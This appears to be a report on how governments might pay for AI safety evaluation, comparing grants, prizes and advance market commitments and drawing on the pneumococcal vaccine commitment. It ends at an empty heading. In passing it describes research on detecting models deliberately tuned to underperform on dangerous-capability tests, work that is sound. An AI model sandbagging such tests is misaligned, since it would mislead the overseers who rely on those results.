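# Public purchase commitments for AI safety evaluation, and how rent capture affects the incentive

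## What a government buys when it pays for safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely. The companies that train and sell AI models (developers) run these evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes and a small number of independent organisations also run them. Whoever builds or runs an evaluation is the evaluator. The results matter for policy because many frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, have promised to take particular precautions once a model reaches a stated level of capability, and evaluations are needed to measure whether it has.

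A government that wants more or better safety evaluation can hire testers, give grants to researchers, or promise money to whoever delivers a specified result. Promises to pay for results have been tried in vaccines, spaceflight and driverless vehicles. The most ambitious version of such a promise is an advance market commitment. None is known to exist for AI safety evaluation, so the argument for one has to draw on economics and neighbouring fields. It also has to begin by distinguishing the products on offer, because "evaluation" covers several that would sell on quite different terms.

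### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm with the system, or how the system might cause harm by itself, and what that would take. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, recommends choosing a particular attacker, such as a person who misuses the public interface to a model, or a thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) but lacks the computing power to train it much further. An attacker with unlimited resources is a poor starting point because almost any model would look dangerous under that assumption.

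The evaluator then needs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so results can be compared across models and over time. In red-teaming, people (sometimes with automated help) attack the system as a real adversary would. A controlled trial measures "uplift", which is how much the model adds to human ability. In a biology trial, for instance, one group with the model and another with only web search might attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results estimates the extra risk from the model.

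Access to the model comes next and is often the hardest part to get. Evaluators need the model before the developer adds safeguards to test its maximum capability, and the finished version to test the safeguards. They have to repeat the safeguard tests whenever the developer changes the data mix or the safeguards, adds a tool, or builds the model into a larger product. Some tests require the weights themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 proposal for a much larger US testing centre, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for such work, a small number by industry standards. Security is the expensive part, because a government that hosts a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign intelligence services.

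The evaluator then gives the model the tasks, with whatever prompts, tools and further training the threat model allows, and scores the output. The report should describe all of this. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that invited proposals for evaluation research in 2025, required applicants to document the base model, the prompts and the surrounding software. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a half-hearted test.

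### Methods, test suites and assessments

A buyer might want a new test method, a reusable test suite, or an assessment of one model.

A new method measures something that nobody can yet measure reliably. Open Philanthropy's call contained many candidates, including methods for detecting that a developer has fine-tuned a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, and for predicting the results of costly tests from cheap ones. Either would change how everybody tests, and would be free to use once published.

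A test suite is a more ordinary product. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, an October 2026 suite of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

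Test suites become less useful over time. If the questions leak into a model's training data (contamination), its score becomes meaningless, which is why Scale kept the DualChem data away from developers. Models also improve until a test can no longer distinguish between them. By early 2025, one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, as Open Philanthropy noted when it asked for harder tests.

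An assessment applies existing methods and test suites to one model and produces a report. It goes out of date faster than the other goods because it describes the model as it was on the day of the test. It is also what a minister deciding on a release needs most immediately.

### Why private demand falls short

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that firms do too little research because they collect only a fraction of what it is worth. Knowledge is non-rival (one person's use leaves as much for everyone else), and its owner can only partly exclude others from using it. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for public funding of innovation on this argument. It adds that the shortfall is worse where an innovation has benefits that no one pays for, as when a vaccine protects people who never took it. The Center for Global Development, a think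 tank in Washington, cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

Nobody has produced a comparable figure for safety evaluation, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain kind of model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon. Other developers, insurers, customers and governments would like to know this, and most of them can read the finding without paying for it. The harm from a missed danger also falls largely on outsiders. If criminals use a model to break into hospitals, the developer may lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospitals and their patients bear the rest of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on tests.

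Another problem, which most research doesn't have, is that the firm best placed to pay for an evaluation may not want to know the result. A bad result can delay a launch, require the firm to spend money on safeguards, or give a regulator a reason to act.

Developers still have reasons to pay for some safety evaluation themselves. They need capability tests to decide which safeguards to build, and the Frontier Model Forum counts safety as part of a model's overall performance, so some failures are product defects that a developer would pay to find. But developers will probably spend much less on tests whose results are mainly for outsiders than on tests that help them.

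The public-good argument is strongest for methods. It is weaker for test suites, because the owner has to keep part of the suite secret anyway and can charge for each use. Public money alone may not be enough to buy an assessment of an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot test the model without the developer's consent unless a law requires the developer to allow it.

### How the money moves, and who bears the risk

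Under push funding, the government pays for effort before anyone knows the result. The usual form is a research grant, either for a stated project or for a researcher's broad agenda. An R&D contract is stricter because it sets a timeline, a budget and deliverables. Under one such contract, NASA agreed to pay Lockheed Martin $247.5 million to design and test a quiet supersonic aircraft. If the research fails, the government has usually already paid the researchers for their time.

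Under pull funding, the government pays only when someone delivers a specified result, so the people doing the work bear the risk of failure. A prize is the simplest case. An absolute prize is a lump sum for meeting a stated target. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice in two weeks. A relative prize goes to whoever beats the other entrants, like the $2 million that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. The funder pays once, at the end, and the losers bear their own costs.

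An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if the product meets a specification. Any qualifying supplier can sell under it. Suppliers are paid for each unit sold, so they bear the risk that the research fails and, depending on the terms, some of the risk of low demand. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines suited to low-income countries.

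A procurement contract is an agreement to buy specified work from a chosen supplier. The government commonly pays on delivery or by a regular fee. The supplier bears the risk of cost overruns if the price is fixed, while the government bears it if it reimburses costs. Milestone payments fall between funding work up front (push) and paying only for results (pull). The government pays agreed sums as the supplier meets intermediate targets, so the supplier risks the cost of the current stage and the government risks what it has paid for earlier ones. NASA adopted milestone payments in the 2000s, after legal and procurement challenges ended a contract with Kistler Aerospace to resupply the International Space Station. It held an open competition instead and paid a fixed amount for each milestone, which allowed companies with less capital, including SpaceX, to take part.

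The amount of money wasted depends on rent, which is any payment above the minimum for which a supplier would do the work. If a laboratory would build a test suite for as little as $2 million and the government pays $5 million, the rent is $3 million.

Pull funding complicates this sum, because a supplier needs compensation for the chance of getting nothing. A laboratory that spends $2 million for a one-in-four chance at a prize breaks even on average only if the prize is at least $8 million, so a winner who receives $8 million has earned no expected rent. If the payment arrives three years after the spending, and the laboratory's capital costs it 12% a year, the break-even prize rises to about $11.2 million. At a government's borrowing cost of 4%, it would be about $9 million. These figures are invented, but Clancy and colleagues make the general point that private performers pay more for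 capital than governments do, and that because the difference compounds, pull funding can become a much more expensive way to buy the same research over long horizons. It can also shut out capable groups that have no patient investors, which is a serious objection for the many evaluators that are non-profits or university laboratories.

Suppliers also worry about what economists call hold-up, where one side invests and the other then uses its bargaining power to pay less or charge more. A government that promised money for a vaguely described result could declare that the finished work fell short and refuse to pay, and a court would struggle to overrule it. Firms that foresee this invest less or stay away. Clancy and colleagues contrast a promise to reward work on pandemic preparedness with a promise to reward a coronavirus vaccine of at least 75% efficacy against two genera of the virus.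 Only the vaccine target is precise enough to enforce against the funder.

### Three questions for choosing a mechanism

Clancy and colleagues first ask whether the funder can state the problem people should work on, specify what would count as a solution in terms someone could verify, and identify capable performers in advance, either directly or through a tender or an expert panel. The answers determine what kind of contract the funder can write, and so which mechanisms it can use.

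| Can the funder articulate the problem? | Specify the solution? | Identify performers? | Mechanisms that make most use of what it knows | Also open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | Field building; R&D tax credit | None |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Researcher-based grant; research by the government's own staff | Field building; R&D tax credit |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prize | Field building; R&D tax credit |
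| Yes | No | Yes | Coordinated research programme; research joint venture; R&D contract | Field building; R&D tax credit; researcher-based grant; research by the government's own staff |
| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prize; milestone payments; AMC; per-unit subsidy | Field building; R&D tax credit; relative prize |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract; project-based grant; loans and loan guarantees | All of the above |

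Field building means training people and creating shared resources for a whole discipline. In a coordinated research programme, managers with real authority steer a portfolio of projects, as they do at DARPA. A research joint venture pools the staff and facilities of a government agency and an outside institution. A per-unit subsidy is a fixed payment for each unit a firm makes or sells. An R&D tax credit lowers the tax bill of any company that does research.

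The preference for the mechanisms in the fourth column is only a presumption, and the authors acknowledge that the yes-or-no answers are matters of degree. Some of them have a professional interest in pull funding, including one who works at the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs such schemes. Even so, AMCs appear among the preferred mechanisms for only one of the six patterns.

In American biofuel policy, guaranteed demand was not enough for a technology that wasn't ready. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of corn ethanol and cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants. Corn ethanol already had a mature production process and lacked only demand, so it met its targets through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that the regulator repeatedly cut the required volumes.

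Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as an example of a problem whose solution cannot be specified. They note that a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like, or how to test for one. The testing problem matters most here because, if no test exists, a government that commissions a new test method has no standard for judging whether the supplier has delivered it.

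New methods are therefore mostly problems that a funder can describe but not solve on paper. The field is small and its leading groups are well known, so a government can probably identify capable performers and use an R&D contract, a joint venture or a managed programme. If it doubts its ability to pick them, it can hold a contest and reward the best entry. For some methods, it might also be able to set a verifiable target. To buy a way of detecting models that a developer has tuned to underperform, for example, it could prepare a set of models, tamper with half of them, and pay whoever sorts them correctly. The contract could not establish whether a method that catches planted faults would also catch natural ones.

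Test suites are easier to specify. A buyer can write down the subject, the number of tasks, the human comparison group, the format and the share of questions to keep secret. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, which a buyer can also check. The difficulty is construct validity, meaning whether a high score corresponds to a high capacity for real-world harm. Open Philanthropy concedes that this is often hard to assess, so a government could pay for suites that meet the whole specification but measure the wrong thing. If the specification includes expert review of validity, an absolute prize, milestone payments or an AMC becomes workable, as does a procurement contract if the supplier is obvious.

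For DualChem, the government worked with a chosen company under a joint research agreement rather than making an open purchase commitment. The two sides announced the agreement in February 2025, about twenty months before the suite appeared.

A government that wants one model assessed can usually specify the model, the tests, the conditions and the deadline, and can draw up a shortlist of evaluators to whom the developer will grant access. A procurement contract that pays for a competent report, whatever its verdict, suits this work, as does testing by civil servants. Clancy and colleagues recommend in-house staff or closely vetted contractors when the work involves secrets or the analysis needs protection from outside interests, as when the Food and Drug Administration reviews a new medicine.

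An AMC therefore suits fewer situations than the broad case for public funding might suggest. It needs a product that a contract can describe, several possible suppliers whom the government cannot rank, and enough units to sell. Vaccines are sold in hundreds of millions of doses, whereas a test suite would be sold by the licence or by the run on one model, to a handful of frontier developers and a few governments. Clancy and colleagues think a procurement contract may work better where the government is the main customer, because the user of the product writes the requirements. An AMC makes more sense if private buyers will pay part of the cost, which depends on how much developers want the results or whether the law requires them.

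### Who pays in late 2026

Developers pay for their own testing and decide which outsiders may test unreleased models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give deep access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring around the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements followed a series of incidents with the company's AI agents and a voluntary accord at the White House in September, so political pressure helped create the demand for outside testing.

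Philanthropy supplies push funding. Under its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were released, the British and American institutes tested them with several benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had funded under an earlier call. This is decent evidence that grants can produce test suites that governments want, even when no government has promised to buy them.

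The main public buyer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

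CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased systems, according to the Commerce Department count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

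No company or agency has a legal duty to act on the results, and the public has lately seen little of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* in September. By November CAISI had no permanent director, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). This secrecy weakens the public-good case for the spending, because an assessment that only a few officials read may still inform a decision, but other developers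 and evaluators can't learn from it.

CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the money available this year at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

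The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News puts the ratio at about eight to one. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding and ABC News counts only the $10 million appropriation. Both imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The European Commission has hired outside suppliers through procurement contracts.

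Almost all of this money goes to staff, grants and contracts. The Center for Global Development, which advocates pull funding, listed mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion that were awaiting funders in August 2026. They covered medicines, vaccines, water sensors and livestock methane, but not AI evaluation. CAISI could not easily fund a commitment itself, because its annual appropriation equals the purse of the Ansari XPRIZE and is 1/150 of the pneumococcal commitment. American agencies also generally cannot spend an appropriation after the period that Congress sets, while an AMC requires money that will still be available years later. The pneumococcal donors had the World Bank hold their funds in trust, and a commitment for AI evaluation would probably need a similar outside holder.

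## The vaccine purchase commitment of 2007 and the dispute over its price

Pneumococcus is a bacterium and the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but few poor countries could afford it, and it was designed for the strains common in rich countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation therefore pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of a more suitable vaccine. The largest pledges came from Italy ($635 million), Britain ($485 million) and Canada ($200 million).

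Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in low-income countries, ran the scheme, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the doses. UNICEF signed the first contracts in 2010. The scheme ended in 2020, although the last contracts run until 2029. It is the best-documented AMC, but much of the documentation comes from people who helped design it or from consultants Gavi hired.

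### The terms of the offer

The donors first wrote a target product profile, which set minimum technical criteria, including which strains the vaccine had to cover and how manufacturers should package it for clinics with little refrigeration. Pfizer's existing vaccine, which covered seven strains, did not qualify. An independent committee decided whether a new vaccine met the profile, so the donors could not save money by rejecting a good product. Manufacturers could sign provisional contracts before the committee ruled, as GSK and Pfizer did in March 2010. The committee approved GSK's vaccine in April and Pfizer's new one in August.

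Approval alone earned a manufacturer nothing. UNICEF bought doses only when one of 73 eligible countries asked for them, and the country normally had to contribute about $0.20 a dose. This requirement protected the donors from paying for a vaccine that met the specification but nobody wanted to use.

Each manufacturer offered to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at a "tail price" of no more than $3.50 a dose. The donors' fund added $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the manufacturer received $7.00 for each of these. The top-up helped the manufacturer recover the cost of a factory sooner, and the cap protected countries from a price rise once they depended on the vaccine.

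The size of a manufacturer's top-up depended on how much it pledged to supply. The donors expected annual demand to reach 200 million doses, so a company that pledged *X* million doses a year received *X*/200 of the $1.5 billion. In Gavi's example, a pledge of 50 million doses a year would earn 25% of the fund, or $375 million.

### What one contract was worth

The terms in Gavi's *1st supply agreements* are enough to estimate what GSK stood to earn from its first contract. GSK pledged 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 300 million in all. Its share of the fund was 30/200, or 15%, which is $225 million. That paid for a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses.

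| Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Remaining 235.7 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Total: 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

GSK later cut its tail price to $3.05, starting in 2017. At that point UNICEF had yet to receive a little over half of the doses that GSK and Pfizer had promised in 2010. If GSK's own deliveries followed the same pattern, the cut reduced its revenue by about $70 million, to roughly $1.2 billion.

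The top-up was less than a fifth of this revenue, and the rest came from Gavi's ordinary budget and the countries that used the vaccine. By March 2015 the AMC fund had paid out $851 million, while Gavi had spent another $1.18 billion on the same vaccines. The headline figure of $1.5 billion therefore understates the cost of creating the market. An AMC for AI safety tests would have no regular purchases like Gavi's to build on unless developers or governments were already willing to pay a base price.

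### Distant and near targets

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which had no good vaccine. A vaccine for such a disease is a distant target, because companies still have to do most of the research. A year later, a working group at the Center for Global Development suggested that donors could also use AMCs for near targets, where a product is almost ready and companies mainly need to build factories. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) showed with a formal model that the two kinds of target call for different contracts.

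For a distant target, the total payment has to be large enough to make the research worthwhile, and its size matters much more than the schedule of payments. Let *R* be the cost of the research, π the profit a company would expect without an AMC (before paying for research), and β the share of the gains it can keep when it bargains with the buyer. The smallest fund that will persuade the company to start the research is (*R* − π)/β. If the research costs $300 million, the expected profit is $100 million and the company keeps half of the gains, the donors must promise $400 million to fill a gap of $200 million.

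A large fund for a near target can achieve nothing if it is badly designed. In the original plan, donors would have paid a fixed top-up on each dose until the fund ran out. A company with no rivals would eventually collect the whole fund whether it built a large factory or a small one. A small factory would draw the money down more slowly, but the unspent balance would earn interest, so the company would lose nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues show that such a fund gives the company no additional reason to build capacity.

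The three authors sat on the expert group that recommended dividing the fund by supply pledged. Under that rule, pledging 15 million doses instead of 30 million would have halved GSK's top-up to $112.5 million. Judging by the model, an all-or-nothing payment for a stated quantity would work even better, but the donor would need to know what quantity to demand.

Near targets are easier to specify because the product can already be examined. It is harder to promise rewards to several suppliers for distant targets, since a company that expects to share the fund with later entrants has less reason to be first. Politics also tends to favour near targets, because companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than researchers with an early idea, and politicians prefer results while they are still in office.

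Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, found that two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose pneumococcal disease in 2006. Both arrived about when their makers had expected before the AMC. Some supporters hoped the AMC would also bring in a third manufacturer quickly, but the Serum Institute of India did not qualify until 2019, and it had received grants from the Gates Foundation along the way. According to Gavi's summary, the final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, although it did encourage companies to produce multi-dose vials that were cheaper and easier to store.

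This experience therefore provides little evidence about whether an AMC could produce a new method of testing AI systems, which is a distant target. Its lessons about capacity apply better to assessments of individual models than to test suites. An evaluator can copy a finished suite at almost no cost, but each assessment requires trained staff and secure access to a model.

### Uptake and lives saved

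The vaccine spread quickly. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using it by 2016. By 2018 nearly half of the target children in those countries were getting all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. The paper puts the ten-year total at more than 150 million children immunised and 700,000 lives saved. At the initial prices, preventing the loss of a year of healthy life (a disability-adjusted life year, or DALY) cost about $83, which is very cheap by the standards of global health.

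These figures describe the effect of the vaccine. To isolate the effect of the AMC, Kremer and colleagues had to estimate how quickly the vaccine would have spread without one. They compared it with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in children, because Gavi paid for that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. They rejected other vaccines that were old, were rarely used in rich countries or went to older children. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. This ratio reached one almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

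If the pneumococcal vaccine had caught up only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine did, an estimated 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised, adding up the gap for each year. At three doses per child and about 0.063 DALYs saved per dose, this comes to a loss of more than 12 million years of healthy life.

One strength of the comparison is that Gavi subsidised both vaccines, so its ordinary support cannot explain the whole difference. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, and they differed in other ways. A campaign to raise awareness of pneumococcal disease had begun before the AMC, and the WHO had already recommended vaccination. Rotavirus vaccine also suffered long supply delays. If those delays had technical causes that a purchase commitment could not have fixed, the calculation overstates the AMC's effect. Researchers cannot separate these influences because there was no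 second pneumococcal programme without an AMC, and no set of AMCs with different terms, to compare.

Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. A summary of outside reviews in *Unjournal Evals* points out that their paper did not go through full peer review and that its estimates rest on spreadsheet comparisons. Boston Consulting Group also concluded that it could not attribute the results to the AMC alone. It estimated that the vaccine had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015, but declined to calculate a return on the $1.5 billion.

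As a fallback, the authors argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that the AMC was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of speeding up adoption. This is a persuasive defence of spending the money, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the donors paid too much, because almost any price would pass the same test.

### The case against the price

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), notes that a pneumococcal vaccine already existed and that price, rather than a lack of research, kept it from poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received $1.24 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute, the only manufacturer from a developing country to win a contract, received $75 million. MSF concludes that most of the money subsidized Pfizer and GSK for vaccines they had already largely developed, and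 that it raised their profits by more than was needed to secure their participation.

The dispute centres on the companies' production costs, which they have not published. The expert group interviewed people in the industry, consultants and its own specialists, but could not narrow the range of plausible costs by much. Critics have since claimed that the true costs were far below the estimates used in the design.

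Prices give some indirect evidence. By 2019 Pfizer was supplying the vaccine at a tail price of $2.90, so it could evidently accept less than $3.50 by then. In 2020 the Serum Institute agreed to $2.00, and Gavi (2020) claimed in announcing the deal that the AMC had "now achieved everything it set out to do". At a tail price of $2.00, GSK's first contract would have been worth $450 million less, ignoring GSK's later price cuts. The top-up does not affect this comparison, because it averaged $0.75 per pledged dose for every supplier.

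That $450 million is not a reliable estimate of GSK's rent. The Serum Institute entered a decade later, with grant support and a vaccine that was somewhat cheaper to make. GSK and Pfizer also had to consider sales elsewhere. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose in 2019, and the US government paid $137. A very low price for Gavi might have led those buyers to demand a discount. A company's reservation price, the least it will accept, can therefore be well above its production cost. Kremer and colleagues still think at least one of the two companies would probably have taken part for less than $3.50.

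The main defence of the price is that the companies would not otherwise have built enough capacity. The evidence for this is stronger for Pfizer than for GSK. Pfizer invested $200 million in an Irish plant in 2011 and said that demand from the AMC had prompted it. GSK spent $510 million on a plant in Singapore that opened in 2009, but it had decided to build it in 2004, before anyone announced an AMC. GSK told the evaluators that it had assumed large sales to Gavi's countries at about the price that the AMC later paid. The plant also makes other vaccines. In both cases, the evidence comes largely from the companies' own accounts.

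Even with the top-up, a shortage that reached 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF, citing Gavi's evaluations, says an estimated 26 million children were born without access as a result. Technical problems in production were the main cause of the shortage. But the manufacturers also told Boston Consulting Group that they could not justify building capacity beyond the quantities UNICEF had contracted, which suggests that the contracts influenced investment.

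UNICEF had deliberately contracted for less than the forecast demand. After the first round it left 70% of the fund unallocated, hoping that new manufacturers would enter and prices would fall. MSF criticises both the shortages and the lack of competition, but the remedies conflict. Larger contracts for GSK and Pfizer in 2010 would probably have produced more vaccine sooner but left less money for the Serum Institute. The unallocated money did little to increase competition during the scheme because the Serum Institute, the third manufacturer, entered so late.

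### Why a buyer who does not know the cost should pay more than it

Even a well-designed AMC would probably have overpaid some supplier. Suppose a donor values a dose at $10 and faces one supplier. The lowest price the supplier will accept is equally likely to be $1.50 or $3.00, and only the supplier knows which. If the donor offers $3.00, the supplier always accepts and the donor gains $7.00. If the donor offers $1.50, the supplier accepts only half the time, so the average gain is half of $8.50, or $4.25. The higher offer is better for the donor, although half the time it gives the supplier a rent of $1.50.

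The result depends on how much the donor values the product. If a dose is worth *v* dollars to the donor, the higher offer is better only when *v* − 3 is greater than half of (*v* − 1.5), or when *v* is above $4.50. Below that value, the donor should make the low offer and accept the risk of getting nothing.

Kremer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the actual scheme by comparing the $3.50 price with a price of $2.00, which would have saved $1.50 a dose. If the donors could have used the savings to gain a year of healthy life for every $1,638 (the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009), $1.50 would have bought about 0.0009 of a year. A dose of the vaccine was worth about 0.061 of a year more than the alternative use of the same money. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.061 gives 1.5%, so the donors should have preferred $3.50 if the lower price created more than a 1.5% chance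 that the companies would refuse. The paper's main text gives this threshold as 4%, but the calculation in its appendix gives 1.5%.

The threshold depends on what else the donors could have bought. If they could have gained a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150, the threshold rises to about 25%, and bargaining harder starts to look reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the companies were certain to accept $3.50. It supports paying more than the expected cost for something very valuable, but it does not show that $3.50 was the right price.

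A buyer can reduce the rent by offering a choice between a large order at a low price per dose and a smaller order at a higher price. A low-cost supplier would choose the large order if the smaller one were small enough. But a high-cost supplier would then produce too little, and some children would go without the vaccine. Whenever a low-cost supplier does earn a rent, critics who later learn the true cost can call the deal a giveaway, and officials who fear this may design schemes that buy too little.

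A distant target can reduce this problem, because it may be too early for either side to know what production will cost. The saving in rent is sometimes large enough that a distant target costs the donor less than a near one, even after the donor helps pay for the research.

A government may find it easier to estimate the costs of AI safety evaluation than the vaccine donors found it to estimate theirs, because its own testers know roughly how many expert hours a test suite or an assessment takes. But without an estimate of what the result is worth, it cannot say how large a margin above cost to pay.

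### What made the promise believable

A manufacturer that builds a factory for a single large buyer risks hold-up. Suppose production costs $1 a dose and the cost of the factory, spread over its output, adds another $1. Expanding the factory is efficient until the last dose is worth $2 to the buyer. But if the two sides agree the price after the factory is built, the buyer can ignore the money already spent on it. The manufacturer then receives only a share β of the difference between the dose's value *P* and the production cost *c*, but bears the whole capacity cost κ. It therefore stops expanding when β(*P* − *c*) = κ, or *P* = *c* + κ/β. If the two sides have equal bargaining power (β = ½), it stops when the last dose is worth $3. The manufacturer doesn't make the doses worth between $2 and $3, although each would cost only $2.

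An AMC can help only if the buyer cannot withdraw the money at the bargaining stage. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, the donor locks the fund in a dedicated account. If the donor could take back whatever it didn't spend, it would treat every dollar of top-up as its own money and bargain just as hard as before. In the simple version of the scheme, the promise would then have no effect on investment.

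The pneumococcal donors signed legally binding agreements, a feature that Gavi says the pilot proved workable. They paid the World Bank on fixed schedules or as the scheme needed the money. The bank recorded the payments on its balance sheet with a matching obligation to pass them on to Gavi under the agreed terms. The formal offer to manufacturers included a model supply contract, as a later amendment published by Gavi shows, so a company could read the terms before it invested. With the independent committee judging the vaccines, the buyers could not easily have withdrawn after a change of government in one donor country.

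Locking the fund creates a different risk, because a donor that cannot recover the money may prefer to spend it on a useless product than to leave it in the account, and the supplier will be happy to agree. Kremer and colleagues regard the country's contribution as a "kill switch" for this reason. A health ministry that has to pay even a few cents a dose will refuse a vaccine that does nothing, which also stops the donor's top-up. An AI testing scheme with money set aside for years would need a similar check, such as paying out only when a developer or an agency outside the scheme chooses to use the test and pays part of its price.

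The promise was much weaker on quantity. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of the contracted annual supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For GSK's first contract, that comes to 13.5 million of the 300 million doses. The manufacturers told Boston Consulting Group that they considered a guarantee this small irrelevant. They relied instead on demand forecasts, which proved too optimistic. In some years countries bought up to 20% less than they had said they would need. The companies' production planners began to discount the forecasts, which increased the risk of further shortages.

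A firmer purchase guarantee could also lower the price. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to reduce its tail price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then to $3.30, including on the doses still to come under its earlier contracts. In return, Gavi took on more of the risk of low demand by guaranteeing payment for 80% of the quantities contracted from 2013 to 2015.

In 2020, MSF instead recommended renegotiating the existing contracts to bring GSK's and Pfizer's prices down towards the Serum Institute's. This might well have saved money, because the factories were already running and the companies had little reason to close them. But manufacturers fear this kind of renegotiation when they decide whether to invest. MSF's other proposal, to require suppliers to disclose their costs, avoids this problem if the buyer announces the requirement before suppliers build anything.

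## Prizes and bounties for safety tests, and who entered them

The vaccine donors dealt with large manufacturers that could afford to build a factory and wait for orders. Outside the AI developers, most people who build safety tests work in universities, in small non-profits or alone. Funders have offered them between $20 and $100,000, for anything from a promising idea to a finished benchmark. These sums are too small a basis for predicting how anyone would respond to a large purchase commitment, but the programmes give some evidence of who responds to such offers and how much checking the funder then has to do.

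### SafeBench

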